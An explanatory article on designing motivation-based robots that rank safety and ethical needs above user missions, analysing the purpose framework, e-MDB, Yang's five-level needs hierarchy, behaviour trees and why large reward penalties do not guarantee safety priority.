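# Safety and ethical constraints as top-ranked needs in robots

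## Robots that act on needs and missions

In a motivation-based architecture, a robot has a set of standing objectives and works out for itself how to meet them, whereas an ordinary industrial robot runs a fixed program. Designers build in some objectives, called needs, before the robot is switched on, and users add others, called missions, while it operates. These objectives can conflict, as when a robot that is low on charge also has a delivery to make, so the architecture must include a way to prioritize them. One proposal for aligning such robots with human values is to build in safety and ethics as needs and rank them above every mission.

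Most working robots have no use for a ranking of needs. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count around 5 million industrial robots in use, typically single-purpose machines that repeatedly spray cars or assemble circuit boards. Engineers can check such a machine's movements in advance and keep people out of its reach. Neither precaution works for a robot that shares a corridor with frail people and takes requests from them. Such robots are still rare, but manufacturers are building more of them. About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and around 82,000 are projected to ship in 2026. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, estimates that robots will be part of daily life in 5 to 10 years.

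### Why task instructions are not enough

The instruction "Take this tea to room 12" specifies only a result. It doesn't mention the man with the walking frame halfway down the corridor, the closed bathroom door or the temperature of the cup, because a human carer would take these into account without being told. A user could add more detail, but nobody can list every hazard in a building the robot has not yet seen.

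The problem is worse for robots that learn on their own. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on open-ended learning robots, which set their own goals and learn new skills by exploring. Algorithms called intrinsic motivations steer this exploration towards whatever is novel or surprising, or whatever the robot is getting better at. During these periods, the robot is not following any user's instructions. It might teach itself to open doors, which nobody asked it to do. This skill would help it reach places where it later has work to do, but in a care home it could also let the robot into residents' bedrooms. Baldassarre and colleagues regard these robots as the hardest case for alignment because their design makes them the most likely to acquire behaviour that people do not want.

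People also tend to give robots mostly prescriptive instructions, which specify what to achieve, and leave proscriptions, which specify what the robot must never do on the way, to common sense. A proscription is most useful when its wording does not depend on the place or the task. For example, Baldassarre and colleagues describe a rule against harming living beings, which could protect animal species that the designer has never heard of, but only if the robot recognises them as alive.

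### The basic terms

A *purpose* is what a designer or user wants from the robot, as that person conceives it. The robot can act on a purpose only once it has an internal representation of it. A *need* is a representation that the designer supplies in advance and that holds whatever task the robot has. The usual example is keeping the battery charged. A *mission* is an objective the robot takes on from a user during operation, such as sorting fruit or delivering tea. Robots can also generate their own missions, such as learning to open doors, as sub-goals that help them reach objectives they already have.

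A robot's representation of a purpose can differ from what the user meant. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system in which a language model questions the user about vague requests, such as the test input "Place the apples where they belong", until the user decides that the robot's restatement of the purpose is right. Needs are not clarified with each new user in this way, so the designer has to get them right beforehand.

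A *drive* is a number that measures how urgent a need or mission is. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues require it to be zero only when the objective is satisfied, and to rise smoothly as the robot gets further from satisfying it. If *b* is the battery's charge as a fraction of full, the simplest drive for the charging need is 1 − *b*, which is 0 with a full battery and 0.7 with 30% left. For a delivery, the drive could be the remaining distance between the cup and the resident's table. The vocabulary comes from psychology, but a drive is only a short mathematical expression in the control software and does not imply that the robot feels a lack.

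The drive for "do not hurt people" is harder to define than the drive to recharge. A robot can recharge after its battery runs down, but a drive that rose only after an injury would come too late to protect the person injured. The designer therefore needs to base the drive on a prediction, such as the estimated chance of harm over the next minute.

*Utility* is a single number that scores how well an outcome meets the robot's objectives. Tea on the table, for example, has a higher utility than tea on the floor. *Reward* is the number a learning robot receives at each step. A designer might give the robot a reward of 1 on the step that completes a delivery and 0 on all the others. The robot learns by adjusting its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, so that it collects more reward over time.

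A *constraint* is a condition that every permitted action or policy must meet. "Carry no drink hotter than 60°C" is a constraint, and a robot that carries a hotter drink violates it, however quickly it makes the delivery. "Keep drinks as cool as is practical" gives the robot a quantity to improve, and the robot could accept a warmer drink in order to deliver it faster.

### Safety and ethics as needs

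Baldassarre and colleagues propose that needs can encode ethical and safety constraints, which they say designers often rank above operational missions so that the robot complies with human-centred values. They leave the detailed treatment of ethics out of their paper, so they show where such values could go in the architecture but do not yet offer a method for writing them.

Treating safety and ethical constraints as top-ranked needs is sensible because a robot's needs are present before the first user arrives and apply both while it explores and while it works. Users do not have to remember to ask for these constraints. But only some needs are meant to have the top rank. Charging the battery is also a need, and a care-home robot that put it above everything else would roll past a resident who had fallen.

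The proposal covers both physical safety and value alignment, which are rather different. Physical safety means that the robot should not run into people, burn them or knock them over. Engineers have worked on this for a long time. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on AI, traces the field from industrial robots, where the main tools were hazard analysis and redundancy, to collaborative robots, which added limits on force and pressure. It discusses value alignment only with the newest generation of robots, and calls it behavioural safety.

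Ethical constraints cover privacy, dignity and honesty, and a robot can violate all of them without touching anyone. It might enter a bedroom without knocking, mention a resident's diagnosis in the hallway, or get a confused woman to lunch by falsely telling her that her daughter is waiting in the dining room. These constraints also tend to be handled in a different part of the robot from collision avoidance. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a layered arrangement in which a high-level planner can rule out forbidden goals or unsafe sequences of tasks, while low-level controllers handle collision avoidance. Low-level controllers work with distances and speeds, which sensors measure well, but no sensor can measure whether a robot is respecting someone's dignity.

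Safety and ethical constraints overlap in places. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) distinguishes physical safety from psychological safety, meaning freedom from stress and discomfort. Residents in the study wanted the robot to give a signal before overtaking them, and a fright can cause someone unsteady on their feet to fall. Safety can also conflict with ethical constraints. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research on a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about filming an older person who had asked for it to stop, whereas caregivers thought the observation was necessary for their work. The findings led to software that analyses the movement of a person's joints and does not store the camera data.

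The same study gives some idea of how much "human-centred values" must include. Zhong and Schmiedel asked 23 residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders at a nursing home what mattered in a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. They identified 22 values, among them courtesy, calmness and efficiency, and grouped most of them under safety, autonomy, privacy, care and trust. Privacy had three parts: control over personal information, over one's room and physical space, and over one's company.

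One caregiver called residents' safety "the top priority for the care team". But competence came up most often, and individuality and trust also came up more often than safety. Autonomy came up much less, but every group agreed that a resident who refuses therapy should have the last word. How often people mention a value is evidently a poor guide to where they would rank it. This is one small sample from one home and one use of a robot, but it shows that "put human values first" is too vague to serve as a specification.

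### Two ancestors of the ranking

Asimov (1942) ranked the obligations of fictional robots in *Runaround*, before real robots could use such a ranking. Under his three laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. In the terms used above, preventing harm to people comes first, missions come next, and the robot's need to preserve itself comes last.

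The plot depends on the ranking of the laws breaking down. Speedy, a robot on Mercury, receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. Because Speedy was expensive, its makers had strengthened the law of self-protection. At a certain distance from the pool, that law balances the law of obedience, and Speedy runs in circles there until one of the engineers risks his own life and the first law takes over. Although the laws are formally ranked, the lower two act in Speedy like forces with adjustable strengths, so a strong enough lower law can offset a weak higher one.

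The other source is psychology. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) arranged human needs in five sets: physiological needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation. When a more basic need is badly unmet, the others become less pressing, so a starving person thinks of little but food. Roboticists still borrow the scheme. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) proposes an equivalent of Maslow's hierarchy for a robot's motivation.

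The analogy needs care, because Maslow's safety needs concern the organism's own safety. If they were copied unchanged, a robot would look after itself first, which is close to the reverse of Asimov's order and of what a care home would want. Maslow also did not think the order was strict. He listed several kinds of exception, including people who give up everything for an ideal, and he denied that one need must be fully satisfied before the next emerges. Using figures he called arbitrary, he described an average citizen as satisfied 85% in physiological needs, 70% in safety and 10% in self-actualisation at the same time.

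### A robot with a cup of tea

Suppose a care home resident has asked for tea, and the robot is holding a hot cup. It can take route A, which is quick, take route B, which is slower but much safer, or wait where it is and deliver nothing. A delivery that takes *t* seconds scores 30 − 0.05*t* points.

| Option | Time | Chance of scalding a resident | Score before safety counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 60 seconds | 1% | 30 − 3 = 27 |
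| Route B | 180 seconds | 0.01% | 30 − 9 = 21 |
| Wait | no delivery | 0% | 0 |

All of these numbers are invented. The risks may seem small on a single trip, but they add up. Over 10,000 deliveries, route A would scald about 100 people and route B about one. In a home with 20 deliveries a day, route A would cause a scald every five days on average, and route B one every 500 days. Rachman and colleagues similarly calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

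If the robot only maximises the score, it always takes route A, because A scores 6 points more than B and the formula has no term for the residents. If the designer adds a need, "do not scald anyone", and ranks it strictly above the delivery, the mission counts only among options that tie on safety. Waiting is certain to meet that need, while route B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing it, so the robot waits and the resident never gets any tea. Most people would probably choose route B, which neither rule selects.

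Two questions remain. The first is how to ensure that a safety need still outranks the mission after the robot has planned its route, learned from its rewards and heard from an insistent user. The second is whether the ranking should be absolute, given that the only option in the table with no risk is to do nothing.

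## Two designs that treat safety as a need

Two research groups have described needs-based architectures in enough detail to analyze. Researchers in Rome, A Coruña and Paris developed the purpose framework, and the Coruña group tests the framework's ideas on robots with a control architecture called e-MDB. At the University of Georgia, Qin Yang and Ramviyas Parasuraman designed a five-level hierarchy of needs for teams of robots. Both groups would put safety ahead of missions, but they use "priority" in several senses, and in some of them a mission can take precedence over a safety need.

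### From a purpose to a drive

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, call the robot's internal version of a purpose a *desire*, and the arrangement that satisfies it in a particular place a *goal*. If a user's purpose is to have fruit sorted into separate containers, the goal could be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. Needs and missions are both desires. The researchers revised and retitled the paper in April 2025, replacing "desire" with "robot purpose" but keeping the division into needs and missions.

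Desires are defined independently of any particular place, because a robot may end up in buildings that neither its designer nor its user has seen. In each new building, it must work out which goals belong to which desire. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that it could segment the scene into objects, identify the ones that matter and generate candidate arrangements. Needs depend on this step as much as missions do. A robot whose top-ranked need is to avoid scalding people could still spill tea on someone asleep under a blanket if it mistook the person for a pile of laundry.

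Each need has an *encoding space*, which is the set of measurements relevant to it. For self-preservation, these might be the battery level and the condition of the wheels and gripper. A utility function assigns a number to every point in the space, and the need consists of all the points whose number is not zero. Negative numbers mark outcomes to avoid, and Baldassarre and colleagues regard them as critical for safety and ethics. For example, a need not to scald anyone would consist of the points where someone is scalded, and the robot would meet it by avoiding them.

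The framework's formal conditions for alignment do not fit a need of this kind well. They cover two cases. In the first, the user is content if the robot can reach at least one state that satisfies the purpose, with a competence above some threshold. In the second, the robot must be able to reach every such state, or as many as possible, because the user will choose among them later. Both conditions specify what the robot must be able to achieve, and neither expresses the requirement that safety mostly involves, which is that the robot never cause certain outcomes on any route to any goal.

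Designers can also build in a need without writing a utility function for it. Baldassarre and colleagues call this an implicit need and give the example of an obstacle-avoidance reflex. Explicit needs, such as keeping the battery charged, have a utility function that the robot can weigh against its other objectives. Safety and ethical constraints may take either form. An urgent mission cannot outweigh a reflex, because the reflex has no utility to compare. However, the robot cannot use a reflex to plan. A reflex would stop the tea robot in front of a resident, but it would not steer the robot towards the corridor with fewer residents.

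In e-MDB, drives connect needs and missions to behaviour. The robot acts to reduce its drives, and in the process discovers goals and learns skills that suit its body. The drives also generate the rewards it learns from. The EU project PILLAR-Robots funded both the framework and the e-MDB experiments described below. Its stated aim on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, is to reach technology readiness level 5, where a technology works in a realistic setting but is still well short of a product.

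### Three ways to settle a conflict

A robot with several needs and missions has to decide which to act on, and Baldassarre and colleagues call this *arbitration*. They describe three methods and do not commit to one.

The simplest design is a hard hierarchy, in which the robot must satisfy high-priority purposes, such as safety, before it turns to lower ones, such as a user's mission. Only the order of the priorities matters, so if the mission has priority 2, the robot behaves exactly the same whether safety has priority 3 or 10.

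Another method selects a purpose at random, with better odds for some than for others. If purpose *i* has priority π*ᵢ* and current utility *Uᵢ*, the robot picks it with probability

exp(βπ*ᵢUᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(βπ*ⱼUⱼ*),

where β controls how strongly the robot favours the leading purpose. Say a safety need has priority 10, a delivery has priority 5, both have a utility of 1, and β is 1. The robot then attends to safety 99.3% of the time. In 10,000 such choices it would put the delivery first about 67 times. If the utility of the safety need drops to 0.5, the two products are equal and the choice becomes a coin toss. A higher β makes the robot more decisive, but it favours whichever product of priority and utility is larger, and that can be the delivery's. This method suits a robot that has to divide its time between exploring and sorting fruit. It is hard to see why anyone would use it for a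 safety need.

When a robot can pursue several purposes together, Baldassarre and colleagues add up the purposes' utilities in a weighted sum, with the priorities as weights. They advise designers to settle conflicts by changing the priorities rather than the utility functions, because the functions describe which outcomes are better within a single purpose. This is sensible advice, but doubling a priority changes the total exactly as much as doubling every utility it multiplies, so a priority of 10 means little until one knows the scale of the utilities.

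They also allow priorities to change while the robot works, depending on the user, the environment, how feasible a purpose currently is or how often the robot has recently succeeded at it. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, propose that the robot should balance its drives autonomously. Adjusting priorities is useful for most objectives, since a robot that keeps failing to open a jar should probably switch to another task. But if a robot keeps failing to stay clear of people in a crowded dining room, the same adjustment could lower the priority of safety, which should not happen. A designer who uses adjustable priorities would have to exempt safety from them.

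### The mission that outbid the battery

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate arbitration with eight imagined trials in which a robot shares a space with a person and a battery charger, by day and by night. The designer has hardwired a need to recharge, with priority 2. The user then gives the robot a mission to be near the person during the day, with priority 10.

In the next two daytime trials, the robot visits the person but neglects its battery and risks running flat. At night the mission has no utility, so the robot goes to charge, and on one of these trips it disturbs the sleeping person. After seeing this, the user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and assigns negative utility to approaching the person at night. The robot then visits by day, recharges when its battery is low, and keeps away from the person at night.

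The example shows how a user can correct a robot without reprogramming it. It is less reassuring as a model for safety, because a priority that the user typed in overrode a need that the designer had built in. With priorities of 10 for visiting and 2 for charging, the robot charges only when the utility of charging is more than five times that of a visit. After the user lowers the priority of visiting to 5, the utility of charging must still be more than two and a half times as high. If both utilities ran from 0 to 1, the robot would keep visiting until its battery was empty, even after the user's correction. The better behaviour in the later trials therefore depends on how the utilities were scaled.

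The framework requires only that a priority be a positive number, so a user could set priorities that override a safety need just as they can override the need to recharge, and the result could be more serious than a flat battery. Designers could prevent this by capping the priorities that users may assign or by using the hard hierarchy for safety. The framework allows both, but the example uses neither and contains no safety need.

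The closest it comes to an ethical constraint is the rule about the sleeping person. That rule belongs to the mission, because the user added it after the robot had already caused a disturbance. If the user cancelled the mission, the rule would presumably go too. Consideration for sleeping people seems like something a designer should supply beforehand as a need, and the first version of the paper lists a similar rule, "do not interrupt humans while they are talking together", among the conventions that purposes might cover.

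### From a user's words to a drive function

The purpose framework offers three ways to align a robot. A designer can hardwire a need, a user can convey a mission through a shared medium such as language, or the robot can infer a mission from examples of results the user liked. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues implemented and tested the second method, using language.

Their system passes a request through three language models in turn. The first restates the request and asks the user questions. It can also use a photograph of the desired result, which a separate vision model describes. The second splits the agreed purpose into missions and gives each one a weight. The third writes a drive function for each mission as a line of Python. The first two are copies of phi4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, and the third is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both phi4 and GPT-4.1 are old by the standards of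 late 2026, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

For the purpose of arranging two apples by colour, the system produced four missions:

| Mission | Weight | The drive is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | the gripper is closed and at the red apple's position |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 | the red apple is on the right half of the table |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | the gripper is closed and at the green apple's position |
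| Green apple on the left | 0.8 | the green apple is on the left half of the table |

The drive for the red apple's place is max(0, 0.5 − *x*), where *x* is the apple's position from left to right. At *x* = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero when the apple reaches the middle of the table.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues instructed the model to give later missions higher weights so that the robot would carry out the steps in order. They describe the weights as relative importance, but the green apple is no more important than the red one. When the robot lets go of the red apple, the drive to hold it jumps back up to 1, which might send the robot back to pick it up again. Multiplied by its weight, however, this drive is only 0.2, while the weighted drive to hold the green apple is at least 0.6. A robot that follows the larger product therefore moves on to the green apple. "Priority" here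 means a place in a sequence of steps, which a safety need doesn't have because it applies during all of them.

To test the dialogue, the researchers chose three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague requests for each task, imitating non-expert users. They then compared the system's final description of each task with an ideal one, scoring how similar the meanings were, with 1 as a perfect match. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Dialogue raised the scores to high and stable levels in all three tasks, whether or not the user supplied a picture. Pictures mainly saved time, as users needed an average of 3 rounds of dialogue with a picture and 4.5 without. Some text-only conversations took as many as 11 rounds.

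The similarity score is a reasonable measure for apples and cylinders, but it would be a worse one for safety. Scores of this type are often high for a sentence and its negation, and the meaning of a prohibition depends on the word "not".

An expert then judged whether the missions and drives were valid. Dialogue with the user made valid missions much more common. The drives were good for sorting cylinders, but 6 out of 15 cases failed for stacking them. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions, because stacking takes more words to specify, some ambiguities remained after the dialogue, and the model that wrote the drives resolved them inconsistently. They found that the drives were practically the same on every run when the purpose was clear, but varied when it was ambiguous. They suggest using that variation as a signal to ask the user more questions. This seems an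 easy and sensible check, and designers could also apply it to needs. However, it would miss a drive function that is wrong in the same way every time, which is part of a more general problem with measurable stand-ins for values.

Finally, the researchers connected the system to e-MDB, which they ran in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently finished in 3 or 4 steps, close to the minimum and with far less wandering than one would expect from a robot that explores only for novelty.

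None of these tests involved a conflict between a safety need and a mission. None of the requests was for anything dangerous or rude, and nobody stood near the table. The expert checked whether the missions would achieve the purpose, whether the weights were suitable and whether the drives worked, all of which concern getting the task done. The prompt for the second model includes a list of the robot's built-in needs, so the model could avoid missions that clash with them, but the tests never required this. The system also has a standard reply for purposes beyond the robot's abilities, "It is impossible to achieve your purpose with this robot", but none for purposes that the robot could achieve and should not. A request to carry an open pan of boiling water through a full dining room would not trigger the standard reply if the robot's arm were strong enough.

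Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues gave the robot one need that reliably comes before every mission, the *alignment need*. Its drive keeps the robot asking questions until it has a coherent version of the purpose. The robot receives no missions until the user confirms that version. The mission generator's weights cannot override the alignment need, because they do not exist yet while that need is active.

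### Five needs, each a condition of the next

The Georgia design applies that principle to a robot's needs in general. Yang (2020), in *Hierarchical Needs Based Self-Adaptive Framework For Cooperative Multi-Robot System*, adapted Maslow's hierarchy into five levels:

1. Safety needs, such as avoiding collisions and operating safely around humans.
2. Basic needs, such as energy and time.
3. Capability needs, which concern whether the robot's hardware suits the task.
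4. Teaming needs, which concern the performance of the whole group.
5. Learning needs, which concern improving the robot's own abilities.

Maslow put bodily needs before safety. Yang reversed that order, so a robot deals with a likely collision before a low battery. The robot must satisfy each level before it moves to the next. Tasks have no level of their own. The robot considers a task only after dealing with safety and energy, when it compares the task's requirements with its capabilities.

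*Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2020) puts the hierarchy into a *behaviour tree*, a branching plan that the robot runs through repeatedly from left to right. The branches end in conditions to check and actions to carry out, and two types of node join them. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that fails, while a selector node stops at the first one that succeeds. A designer can combine these nodes to make the robot meet one need before it does anything else. For safety, a selector holds the condition "it is safe" followed by the action "make it safe", so the robot takes the action only if the condition fails. A sequence then puts this selector first, so the robot does nothing further until the selector succeeds.

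In one pass through such a tree, the robot with the cup of tea might start by checking the corridor. If a resident is too close, it stops or backs away, and the pass ends. If the way is clear, it checks that it has enough charge and time, then that it can carry a cup, and then works out how the team's robots can best divide the work. After that, it plans a route, settles any clash with the other robots and moves. The next pass starts with the safety check again, so the robot interrupts the delivery if a resident steps out of a doorway too close to it.

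What a gate allows depends on how "safe" is defined. A limit of zero risk would again keep the tea robot waiting forever. If the chance of scalding must be below 0.1% per trip, route A fails at 1% and route B passes at 0.01%, so the robot takes route B. But someone has to choose that limit, and the robot would treat every route under it as equally safe and take the fastest, even if a route ten times safer took only a few seconds longer. Yang and Parasuraman give no such limit for harm to people, though they give one for the battery.

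The five levels also leave out ethics. *Self-Adaptive Swarm System (SASS)* (Yang, 2021) assigns safety and basic needs to the robot's planning and control, and capability and teaming needs to its higher-level decision-making. This works for avoiding collisions. Privacy and honesty would need the same rank as collision avoidance, but a robot can hardly respect them without the kind of reasoning this design reserves for higher-level decision-making.

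### A place in the queue

The tree governs a single robot. When several robots make plans that clash, they negotiate, and here "priority" takes on another meaning. Yang's procedure has four steps:

1. Each robot passes data to its neighbours until every robot has the data for the whole group.
2. Robots whose routes might collide form a queue.
3. Each robot sorts the queue by the first criterion on a shared list, such as lowest battery first, and sends the result to the others.
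4. If the results differ, every robot sorts again by the next criterion. When all the results match, the robots act on them, and each one either moves at a constant speed or stops.

Suppose three robots meet at a junction in the care home. One is carrying medicine and has 70% charge. The other two are carrying tea and have 25% and 60% charge. If the robots go in order of lowest battery, the one with the medicine goes last. If urgent tasks go first and battery level only breaks ties, it goes first, followed by the robot with 25% charge.

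The rule that ranks robots by task priority first and then favours low batteries did best in Yang's comparison. It departs from the hierarchy, because the paper places energy on the second level and task priority on the fourth. This is reasonable for traffic, since a robot with 25% charge can wait a few seconds, but it means the designer has to choose the queue's order separately. The queue also ranks only robots, so it leaves out a resident crossing the same junction.

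### What the simulations measured

Yang tested the negotiation in 2020 with 20 simulated robots, which had to divide themselves among three tasks and form a ring around each one. Each step used 0.1% of a robot's battery, standing still used 0.04% and a round of communication used 0.01%. Yang ran ten trials for each priority rule, with different starting charges and no obstacles.

The researchers measured conflicts between the robots' plans, energy use and distance travelled. Favouring robots with low batteries led to fewer conflicts than favouring those with high batteries or using an adapted version of an existing collision-aware method. Negotiation used almost a third of the groups' energy. Conflicts rose rapidly as the test grew from 5 robots with one task to 20 robots with four.

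Fewer conflicts presumably mean fewer collisions between robots, so the results have some bearing on safety as well as on how efficiently the robots coordinated. But the simulation contained no people, so it could not show that the safety level protects anyone.

The rescue paper is more relevant to the question because its robots are meant to work among disaster victims, and Yang and Parasuraman write that the lowest level of needs should guarantee human safety. They simulated five-minute missions, again with ten trials per set-up and no obstacles, using ground robots that could carry eight units per trip and drones that could carry one. Mixed teams that cooperated rescued the most units, used the least energy per unit and had the most consistent results across trials.

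Two needs did hold the robots back in these simulations. A drone whose charge fell below 30% had to leave the mission and recharge for 10 seconds, however many victims were still waiting. This rule, with its stated threshold, is the clearest case in either body of work of a need overriding a mission. The other need was safety, which limited speed. Ground robots that could not see far moved at a tenth of the drones' speed, or a fifth when drones scouted for them. This limit hindered the mission, but the simulations had no obstacles and nobody to run into, so the experiment could not show any safety benefit from moving slowly.

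The meaning of "safety" also varies between papers. In the rescue paper's equations, safety needs stand for the range of a robot's sensors and radio and its top speed. *How Can Robots Trust Each Other For Better Cooperation?* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2021) simulates a rescue after a nuclear leak and defines safety needs as the robot's own health points, speed and sensing range. Radiation reduces the health points, and a robot that runs low retreats to recover. This is safety in Maslow's sense, and a robot that ranked it first would leave a victim behind to protect itself.

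The same paper uses the hierarchy in two incompatible ways. In its formulas, safety is a gate: a robot works out its basic needs only after it has met its safety needs. The worked examples replace the gate with weights of 6 for safety, 4 for energy and 2 for health. One example robot scores 20 for safety and 30 for energy. Both come to 120 when weighted, so safety counts for no more than energy, the need ranked below it. Yang and Parasuraman use these figures to judge how similar two robots' needs are, and hence how far the robots should trust each other, so no safety decision depends on them here.

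### An impatient user

The three meanings of "priority" lead to different results when someone pressures the robot. Suppose the resident who asked for tea says it is extremely urgent, and the robot raises the delivery's priority tenfold.

| Form of priority | What it decides | What the tenfold increase does |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | whether the robot gets as far as considering the mission | nothing, as the safety check still comes first |
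| Place in a queue | which robot gives way | the tea robot passes other robots sooner |
| Number attached to a drive or utility | how much each objective adds to a total | the delivery may now outweigh safety |

For "safety above every mission" to hold even when a user wants something, such as tea, safety has to work as a gate that blocks the mission until the safety need is met. Baldassarre and colleagues include that option in the hard hierarchy, and Yang and Parasuraman build it into their tree.

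Even so, both groups keep returning to numbers, for good reasons. Numbers can represent one route as slightly safer than another, whereas a gate can only allow or block a route. They also let a robot make progress on several objectives at once. Above all, a robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a single reward at each step. The drives in e-MDB supply one, and Yang's later work on innate-values-driven learning builds a robot's reward from weighted needs. A gate in a behaviour tree does not automatically provide a reward, so the designer of a learning robot has to either express the ranking in the reward or enforce it in a part of the system that learning cannot change.

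## Why a large weight is not a priority

The simplest way to put a safety need into a learning robot's reward is to subtract a large penalty whenever the robot hurts someone. The reward is then a *weighted sum*: the designer multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results. With one mission and one safety need, the robot maximises

*M* − *Wh*,

where *M* is the expected mission score, *h* is the chance of harm and *W* is the penalty. Real robots have more terms. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a reward that penalises collisions between the robot or its handler and walls, obstacles or pedestrians. Other terms in the same reward encourage the robot to walk at 0.9 metres per second and to move smoothly.

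However large *W* is, a large enough mission gain can outweigh harm. A gain of more than *W*/100 points outweighs a 1% chance of harm, and a gain of more than *W* points outweighs certain harm. Every finite weight sets an *exchange rate*, which is the amount of mission value that makes up for one unit of lost safety.

### The price of a scald

Suppose the robot with the cup of tea loses *W* points if it scalds a resident. As before, route A takes 60 seconds with a 1% risk, route B takes 180 seconds with a 0.01% risk, and a delivery earns 30 points minus a penalty for each second.

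| Penalty *W* | Cost per second | Route A | Route B | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 27 − 5 = 22 | 21 − 0.05 = 20.95 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 27 − 10 = 17 | 21 − 0.1 = 20.9 | B |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 24 − 10 = 14 | 12 − 0.1 = 11.9 | A |

At *W* = 1,000, the extra safety of route B is worth 9.9 points. In the second row, the robot loses 6 points for the extra two minutes, so it takes route B. In the third row it would lose 12, so it goes back to route A, where the risk of a scald is a hundred times higher. Only the urgency of the mission changed between the rows; the safety weight stayed the same. A scald loses the same number of points in both, but that loss equals about five and a half hours of delay in the second row and less than three in the third.

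Designers often don't work out the exchange rates they have set. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did it for them, using nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before a function rated driving no better than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American teenager. Even the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

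A large penalty may not make safety the top priority, even when designers intend it to. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car-like robot that earns 500 points for escaping a dead end and loses 500 for a crash, values chosen "so that safety clearly dominates". The penalty outweighs the small rewards for moving, but the reward for escaping can still justify a high risk of crashing. An attempt with a 60% chance of escape and a 40% chance of a crash averages +100 points. Although this doesn't rank safety above escaping, the trade-off may be reasonable here because only the robot and its sensors were at risk.

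Designers have little outside guidance on how large the weight should be. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no standard for road vehicles that defines safety in a form designers could use in a reward. In the simplest designs it covers, the designer picks a collision penalty by hand.

### A price is not a limit

A care home would more naturally state a limit, such as a risk below 0.5% per trip, but a penalty cannot always express one. Suppose there is also a route C, which takes 140 seconds with a 0.4% chance of a scald. At the original 0.05 points per second, it scores 23 before the penalty, so it is the best route within the limit. But the robot prefers C to A only if *W* is above 667, and C to B only if *W* is below 513, so no value of *W* makes it take route C.

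Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that for some problems no fixed penalty leads to the best option that meets the requirement. They also object that penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can check whether a robot stays under 0.5%. Cutting the weight *W* from 1,000 to 500 relaxes the requirement just as raising that limit would, but it can pass for routine tuning.

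### How large the weight would have to be

A large enough weight can sometimes reproduce a strict ranking. Take two policies, one of which is safer by *d* while the other gains *g* more points on the mission. The robot chooses the safer one if *Wd* > *g*, or *W* > *g*/*d*. For safety to win every such comparison, it is enough that

*W* > (largest possible mission gain) ÷ (smallest difference in expected harm between policies).

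Policies that tie on harm don't count towards the smallest difference, because a strict ranking also lets the mission decide between them.

In the original tea example, the largest mission gain is 27 points, for taking route A instead of waiting. The smallest difference in harm is 0.0001, between route B and waiting. Any *W* above 270,000 therefore guarantees the ranking, and the robot waits forever, as it would under a strict ranking. (The actual tipping point is 210,000. The formula is cautious because its two numbers can come from different pairs of options.)

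The formula gives a finite weight only if the mission gain has an upper limit and the difference in harm has a lower limit above zero. Designers can cap the mission gain by restricting how much urgency a user may assign. The difference in harm is harder to control. Routes A and B are separate options, but a robot can also drive very slightly slower or pass a resident at a very slightly greater distance. The difference in risk between two such policies can be arbitrarily small, so the required weight has no upper limit.

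With a penalty of *W* = 1,000 points for a scald and 0.05 points for each second, the robot will not spend one more second to reduce the chance of a scald by less than 1 in 20,000. At *W* = 1,000,000, the cutoff is 1 in 20 million. The cutoff never reaches zero, however large *W* is, and some rankings over a continuous range of options cannot be represented by any single reward number. Few care homes would object to a cutoff of 1 in 20 million, but in practice it is hard for the robot to learn from a penalty that large.

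*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves, however, that when a robot can avoid a harm completely, a finite penalty is enough to make it do so, and any larger penalty also works. The proof assumes that the robot's actions have predictable results and that, once failure has become unavoidable, it follows within a bounded time. At the last moment when the robot can still avoid failure, one choice leads to certain failure and another to none, so the difference in harm between them cannot shrink towards zero.

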